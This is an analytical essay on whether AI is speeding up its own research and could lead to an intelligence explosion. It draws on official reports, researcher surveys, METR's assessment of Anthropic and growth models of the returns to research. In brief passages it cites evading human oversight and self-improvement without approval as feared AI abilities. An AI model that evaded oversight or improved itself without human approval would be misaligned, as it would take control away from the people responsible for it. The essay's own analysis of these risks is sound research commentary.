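Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz helped to found, reports every five years. Its first panel, chaired by Peter Stone, another AAAI panellist, reported in 2016 that it had found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It recommended more technical expertise in government and more research on AI's social effects. The third report came out in late 2026, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026)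 lists its 12 main findings. The panel attributed the main advances of the past five years to scaling, which it said was running into limits of data and computing power. It also wrote that risks once regarded as pure science fiction were now emerging. None of the 12 findings mentions an intelligence explosion or automated AI research.

The 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, a report series from the US National Intelligence Council, discussed brain implants that might one day give people superhuman abilities, one of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge had proposed. The 2021 edition listed "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as dangers that were improbable but severe enough to justify planning. It did not explain what would make AI run away, so readers could not use it to decide what to watch for.

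### Self-improvement enters official reports

Official interest grew quickly after ChatGPT. In October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government published several papers on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. In one of them, the Government Office for Science listed abilities that might make a future system an existential threat, including self-improvement, autonomy and the ability to evade human oversight. The office wrote that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely, but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out. It also described five scenarios for 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints to AI that companies believe to be fully general, but gave no probabilities.

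The summit led to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024, including nominees of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. They disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Much of the disagreement was about whether more scaling, with refinements to existing methods, would be enough for rapid progress. The full report of January 2025 put more emphasis on AI that helps with AI research, and the February 2026 version made this its main example of how progress might accelerate dramatically before 2030. That version did not estimate the probability of such an acceleration, and it treated a slowdown and a steady continuation as plausible too. None of the three versions recommended policies, because the governments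 had asked only for a summary of the science.

Outside Britain and the United States, lawmakers sometimes named a mechanism more directly. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible risks of the most capable systems. The Act requires developers of these systems to assess and reduce such risks, and presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It therefore relies on the scale of training to identify the models that need watching, although a model could help train its successors without being unusually large.

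In March 2024, an unofficial group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing went further, declaring that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). This rule would permit most of what laboratories now do, since people approve that work.

### Asking the researchers

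Surveys, unlike the panels, produced numerical estimates. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and within 30 years.

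AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The first survey drew 352 replies, the second 738 and the third 2,778, but only a few hundred people each year answered any one question about an explosion. Some estimated the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions, and others the chance that technological progress in general would become explosively fast.

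| Median chance, once human-level AI exists | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly surpasses people: all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 10% | 75% |
| The same: their most-cited researchers | 5% | 50% |
| AI vastly better than people: AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| The same: AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress: AI Impacts, all three years | 20% | 80% |

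*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, described explosive progress as "possible but improbable". That matches the surveyed researchers' answers for a two-year window. But they thought explosive technological progress likely within 30 years, so most of them were sceptical of a fast takeoff but not of a slow one. Their estimates also varied widely, with the middle half running from 1% to 25% for AI becoming vastly better within two years, and from 5% to 50% for explosive technological progress.

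In a third version of the question, respondents judged how likely an argument was to be broadly correct. According to AI Impacts, the argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, progress will speed up, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median respondent chose "about even", or 41–60%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. That is at least twice the 20% that other respondents gave to explosive progress within two years. The answers are compatible, because five years is longer than two and the argument assumes that AI already does the research. But quoting only one of them can make AI researchers look either dismissive or evenly split.

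Wording affected dates even more. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could outperform people at every possible task, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others when every occupation could be fully automated, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind.

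Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median answers about the speed of any explosion that followed stayed the same. Researchers may have treated timing and speed as separate questions, as they should. Another possible explanation is that people who have not thought much about a question give the same round numbers each time, so the median can stay at 10% or 20% while opinion shifts.

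### Who was in the room

Müller and Bostrom's overall results depended heavily on who was invited and who replied. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded, including 72 from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants had mostly chosen the field because they thought such AI was possible. The median estimate in this group was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years, compared with 50% among the 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The AI Impacts surveys drew on a broader group, but only about 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part.

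In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine in universities. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven participants named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

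Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the difference, people in the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. One student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If so, academics' survey answers may reflect what is respectable to say as well as what they believe, and so may answers from companies where managers encourage such talk.

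The sample cannot show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven of their participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant "exponential growth", with each AI building the next one faster than before. The two parts of that definition describe different things, since plain exponential growth (p = 1) is not a runaway, so two people could accept the definition while agreeing to quite different forecasts.

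The participants were split over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response, because limits precise enough to enforce tend to miss the danger they are meant to flag. Almost all favoured greater transparency. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% of researchers said they would feel most optimistic if AI progress slowed down, and 38% if it sped up. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The earlier question was about AI progress in general, not frontier development specifically, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how far opinion has moved.

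### Who had the idea first

Official bodies assessed only mechanisms that others had proposed. In 2009 and 2016 they repeated Good's idea and judged it remote. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it was trying to build an automated researcher. The British list came out in October, and OpenAI wrote automated research into its safety policy in December. Research automation became central to the international report only after the laboratories had made it a goal.

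The survey designers have a better claim to foresight. The AI Impacts argument about AI doing "nearly all research and development" dates from 2016, seven years before Davidson's model, though it covered all research, not only AI research. But the designers supplied that mechanism themselves and asked respondents only whether it sounded right, not what they thought would cause an intelligence explosion. The surveys therefore cannot show which mechanism AI researchers favoured at the time.

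*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated research might push AI beyond human understanding or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing such research. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in a similar warning in September 2026. Bengio also chairs the international report, so its attention to automated research is not wholly independent of the laboratories' views, and agreement between the two should not count as two separate pieces of evidence. The report would still be worse if it ignored the laboratories, because they know most about their own progress.

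### Wrong about the pace

Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) compared forecasts with actual AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

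Some forecasts were far off. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It passed that mark in April. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey thought AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasters were much more accurate about the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

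*Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presents a standing panel of forecasters and reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader disputed this summary because the question had asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest match. A forecast that 23% of the panel will pick a scenario is not a 23% chance that the scenario will happen.

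These were mostly errors about pace. A forecaster can be right about the mechanism and still misjudge the pace, as Todd did. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolding for agents) and expected all four to keep working until 2028. So far they have, but his forecasts were too slow on about half of the numbers, partly because he had expected progress to fall back halfway towards its older, slower trend.

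A forecast can also get the pace roughly right before its mechanism has been tested. *AI 2027* estimates, in its own update cited by Todd, that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story. That makes it one of the more accurate forecasts, and its figure for the leading company's revenue in September 2026 was too low. But the story's intelligence explosion begins only in March 2027, when AI takes over the coding. Everything before that date could also have come from larger training runs and more spending, so the match so far is evidence for the forecast's pace but little evidence for its mechanism.

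The same caution applies to the sceptics. Researchers whose forecasts about mathematics were off by almost three decades don't deserve much trust when they put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10% or 20%. But those estimates assumed that human-level AI already existed, so expecting it to arrive too late doesn't mean the researchers underestimated the chance of an explosion afterwards.

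## Is automated research already speeding up AI?

AI can do much of a laboratory's work without making the laboratory's models improve any faster. An agent may write code that nobody needed, or finish a job in an hour and then wait two weeks for a training run. Figures on how much work AI does, which companies often publish, are therefore weak evidence that automated research is speeding up AI.

### Code, experiments and opinions

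By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic thought the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers also ask for things they would never have thought worth writing themselves. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on the job, so it was worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

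Code can also pass its tests and still be poor. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software in SWE-bench would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had become about as good as their own by the middle of the year.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that eight times as much code still implies that individual researchers get more than twice as much done. Economists often model output by multiplying the inputs together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If code has a power of one third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If only half the new code is useful, the gain falls to about 1.6. The answer depends heavily on how much of a researcher's work is code, which is hard to measure.

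OpenAI's figures are similar. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's estimate that agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as such numbers suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

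OpenAI's second set of measurements, published in November, showed a possible bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, pointed out that code changed per researcher had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. Experiments are closer to research progress than code is, so this is a reason to doubt that automated research is speeding up AI. But researchers may be choosing better experiments or running larger ones, which a count would miss.

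In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that if the figure covered all of a person's work, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, which the essay considered very unlikely.

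By October, staff who answered informal polls on Slack estimated their speed-up at about 12 times. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. An experiment had also given METR reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

### Trials and tests

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them about 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

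The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. It is poor evidence about 2026 because the tools have improved so much. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and in February 2026 reported time savings of about 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers also withheld tasks from the experiment that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true savings were probably larger.

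Tests of what AI can do by itself show much faster change. Understanding AI summarises most of METR's series on task length, measured in human working time:

| Model | Date | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
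| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

By April 2026 METR had nearly run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models.

The faster growth in this series since 2024 may be due to reasoning models rather than to AI speeding up research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to these models. People developed the first of them in 2024, before AI agents could contribute much to the research.

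Tests based on AI research itself are more relevant. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic also had a group of agents study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score runs from 0%, for a strong model no better than its supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

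Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, rated suggestions from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The rise suggests that models' judgement is improving, but the figures don't show that it is better than researchers' overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

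AI agents still do some research tasks much better than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. A laboratory using such agents will speed up by much less than their best test scores suggest, because people still have to do the tasks the agents do badly.

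### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Finding out whether AI is improving faster requires measuring the improvement itself. METR attempted this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

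METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the METR team was not unanimous. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into a single score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
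|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale adds a larger uncertainty. To put easy and hard tests on one index, METR has to assume how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions it tried fit the data about equally well. Ord's chess ratings example illustrated the same problem. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of the tests.

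METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

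If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be raising the pace by about two thirds (2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67). METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. So far, AI has mostly made human researchers faster.

### What readers cannot check

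Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a list of what makes research faster would be valuable to a rival, but the removals leave outsiders depending on METR's judgement. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

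Critics have used the public evidence to support other explanations. One appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI agents had added to the acceleration from reasoning, some company should have sped up twice, but each sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

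This explanation fits late 2025 well, and METR doubted that AI was the main cause then. The disagreement is about 2026. METR had seen Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress and still favoured AI as the main cause, but outsiders cannot judge how strongly those estimates supported that view.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that it also fitted a jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The scores of newer unreleased models keep rising quickly after the jump, which is evidence against a jump alone. Without the redacted evidence, then, there is a fairly clear acceleration at one company and weak evidence of its cause. METR's access is a good reason to think that AI is responsible for much of the acceleration, but not to treat 80% as a measurement.

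The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of that document that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might meet the threshold imminently.

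### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubling is compatible with the 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported, because researchers must speed up far more than progress does. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

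1. Better algorithms supply only part of progress, and growth in training compute supplies the rest. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, and widened this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
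3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each new improvement takes more work, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold that pace. Cotra therefore raised the estimate to about tenfold, and called it very uncertain.

Anthropic estimated in 2024 that the effective compute of the best models grew 35-fold a year. If training compute supplied a factor of five, algorithms supplied a factor of seven. Doubling the pace of this growth means an increase of 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, in a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, algorithms have to supply a factor of 245. Since 245 is about 7^2.8, algorithms would have to advance about 2.8 times as fast as before.

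The same method gives very different answers across METR's range. These figures apply the first two steps and assume that AI caused all of the acceleration:

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Gain in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3 times | 4.7 times | 22 times |

If the pace has doubled but would have reached 1.2 without AI, AI has multiplied labour by only about 4.3. The estimate depends just as much on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the eightfold gain in the third row falls to about 4.4-fold, and with a weight of 0.3 it rises to about 32-fold.

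Cotra noted that tenfold is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, because the calculation could also have fit an answer of 4 or 20, and METR's trial showed how badly people judge their own speed. The general argument is still sound. As long as experiments need chips and training compute grows at its old rate, a large gain in what researchers can do produces a much smaller gain in progress.

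Cotra compared a tenfold gain in this sense to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and who does everything, including reading and talking to colleagues, ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many researchers could not achieve the same, because larger teams spend more of their time coordinating.

### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI makes research much faster, discoveries elsewhere should be speeding up too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which used public records gathered in August 2026, found that people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. It found no dramatic acceleration in improvements to algorithms and code.

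Optimisations are the closest of these to AI research, so their slow growth is evidence against a large speed-up, though not strong evidence, because AI companies keep their best algorithms secret and can use stronger models and far more computing power than outsiders. The records end before AI solved many well-known mathematical problems in the autumn, so "somewhat" probably understates the change in mathematics. The discovery of vulnerabilities may have sped up first because an agent can often check one quickly by running the attack.

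### Ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it?

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's result put the real world several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Others had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

METR estimated the pace of progress as a whole, while *AI 2027* gives the pace of algorithmic progress alone, so METR's figures must be converted before the two can be compared. In the story, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast early in 2026, twice as fast later that year and three times as fast in January 2027. By the arithmetic above, METR's central estimate for October 2026 converts to 2.8 times if AI caused the whole acceleration, which is up to three months ahead of the story. If AI caused 80% of it, the figure is about 2.1, which is on schedule.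 METR's low estimate of 1.3 converts to 1.5, which the story reaches more than half a year earlier. Its high estimate of 3 converts to 4.7, close to the *AI 2027* forecast for the superhuman coder in March 2027.

The best estimate is that AI research is speeding up about as fast as *AI 2027* described, or slightly faster, but most of the acceleration in that story comes after March 2027. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

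## Would the speed-up feed on itself?

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Progress might continue at that pace, or each generation of better models might speed it up further. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better AI increases the amount of research done, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make, so whether the acceleration compounds depends on which effect is stronger.

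### The condition for a runaway

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of a chip, and L is research labour. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, this reduces to the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 − β. Since β is above zero, p is below 1, and every doubling takes longer than the last.

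Automation removes the limit on researchers. Once AI does all the research, C chips running software of efficiency A supply an amount of labour L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, p = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means that r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. When research labour grows steadily, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of labour, so researchers can estimate r from past data without waiting for full automation.

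Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which gives p = 1.2 and r = 1.5. Suppose the software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who get 1.52 times as much done. But a further gain of 1% has become 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as hard. Growth therefore speeds up by a factor of 1.52/1.32, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 87% as long. The result is sensitive to β, as the following figures show for λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months:

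| β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 87% as long | 26 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | equally long | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 115% as long | 91 months |

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

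### A year's progress in five weeks

The best-known estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 compared progress in three fields of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They combined these with a recent estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. On these numbers, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today.

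Chan and colleagues say this would happen if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed. Horvitz, whose AAAI panel was sceptical of the idea in 2009, co-wrote the paper, as did senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The 17-month estimate is less certain than the conclusion that r is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means that extra researchers make one another more productive, but λ is supposed to represent the opposite, duplicated work. In the worked example above, r is slightly higher, at 1.5, but reaching the tenfold pace takes about 31 months because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio.

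The estimates of r are uncertain too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a new one to a list that also includes work by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
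| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1, and none lies wholly below it.

Chan and colleagues name biases in both directions. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Counting authors is a crude measure of labour and could bias the estimate either way. Their most serious worry is that the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to better software may also have required more computing power. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones.

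That effect could be very large. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who broke down a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year. Compared with the recent growth of laboratory staff, that rate would put r at roughly 0.1. This is the most pessimistic reading, because a laboratory that stopped adding chips would still have the large computers it already owned and could look for methods that work well at that size.

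### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. To keep doubling the density of chips every two years, the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also observed that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

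The history of chips is weaker support for Thorstad than it looks. Over those four decades density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which puts r at about 5. Ideas did get much harder to find, but the returns were still far above the threshold. However, the figure for research effort covers spending on laboratories and equipment as well as people. In a software explosion only labour grows, so the relevant r would be lower.

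His point about linear gains depends on the scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows. Ord adds that switching between a scale and its logarithm doesn't change whether growth becomes infinite by a certain date, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam objected more directly in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but calculated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, and thought real research was harder for AI than benchmarks suggested.

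Less than six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which largely rebuts the claim that nothing is accelerating, at least for that company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the assessment does not rebut Naam's calculation, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing while METR measured its progress, and a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without that growth. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which leaves Naam's doubts about messier research unresolved.

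Naam may differ from Chan and colleagues partly because they address different questions. Naam's figure describes the current loop, in which people still do much of the work, while r describes a loop in which AI does all of it. A weak loop today could therefore become a strong one later. Chan and colleagues agree that gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, though they think newer systems are getting close.

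Naam's chart of the loop's strength also uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists. In a note for METR (2026), two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described the paper's numerical estimates as very loose and a first draft. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

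### Chips for experiments

Millions of automated researchers would still have to share the chips they use to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson note that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often focus on such hardware limits.

The equation above leaves out this problem because labour is its only input. Suppose instead that labour and chips for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed when she estimated how much AI had helped Anthropic's researchers. If λ is 0.6 for both inputs together, labour contributes 0.3. With β still at 0.4 and the supply of chips fixed, r falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the feedback loop fades.

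The usual reply is that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the number of experiments grows in step with efficiency, r goes back to 1.5. This reply holds only if small experiments remain informative. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, because they also let developers train more ambitious models, and the experiments have to grow to match.

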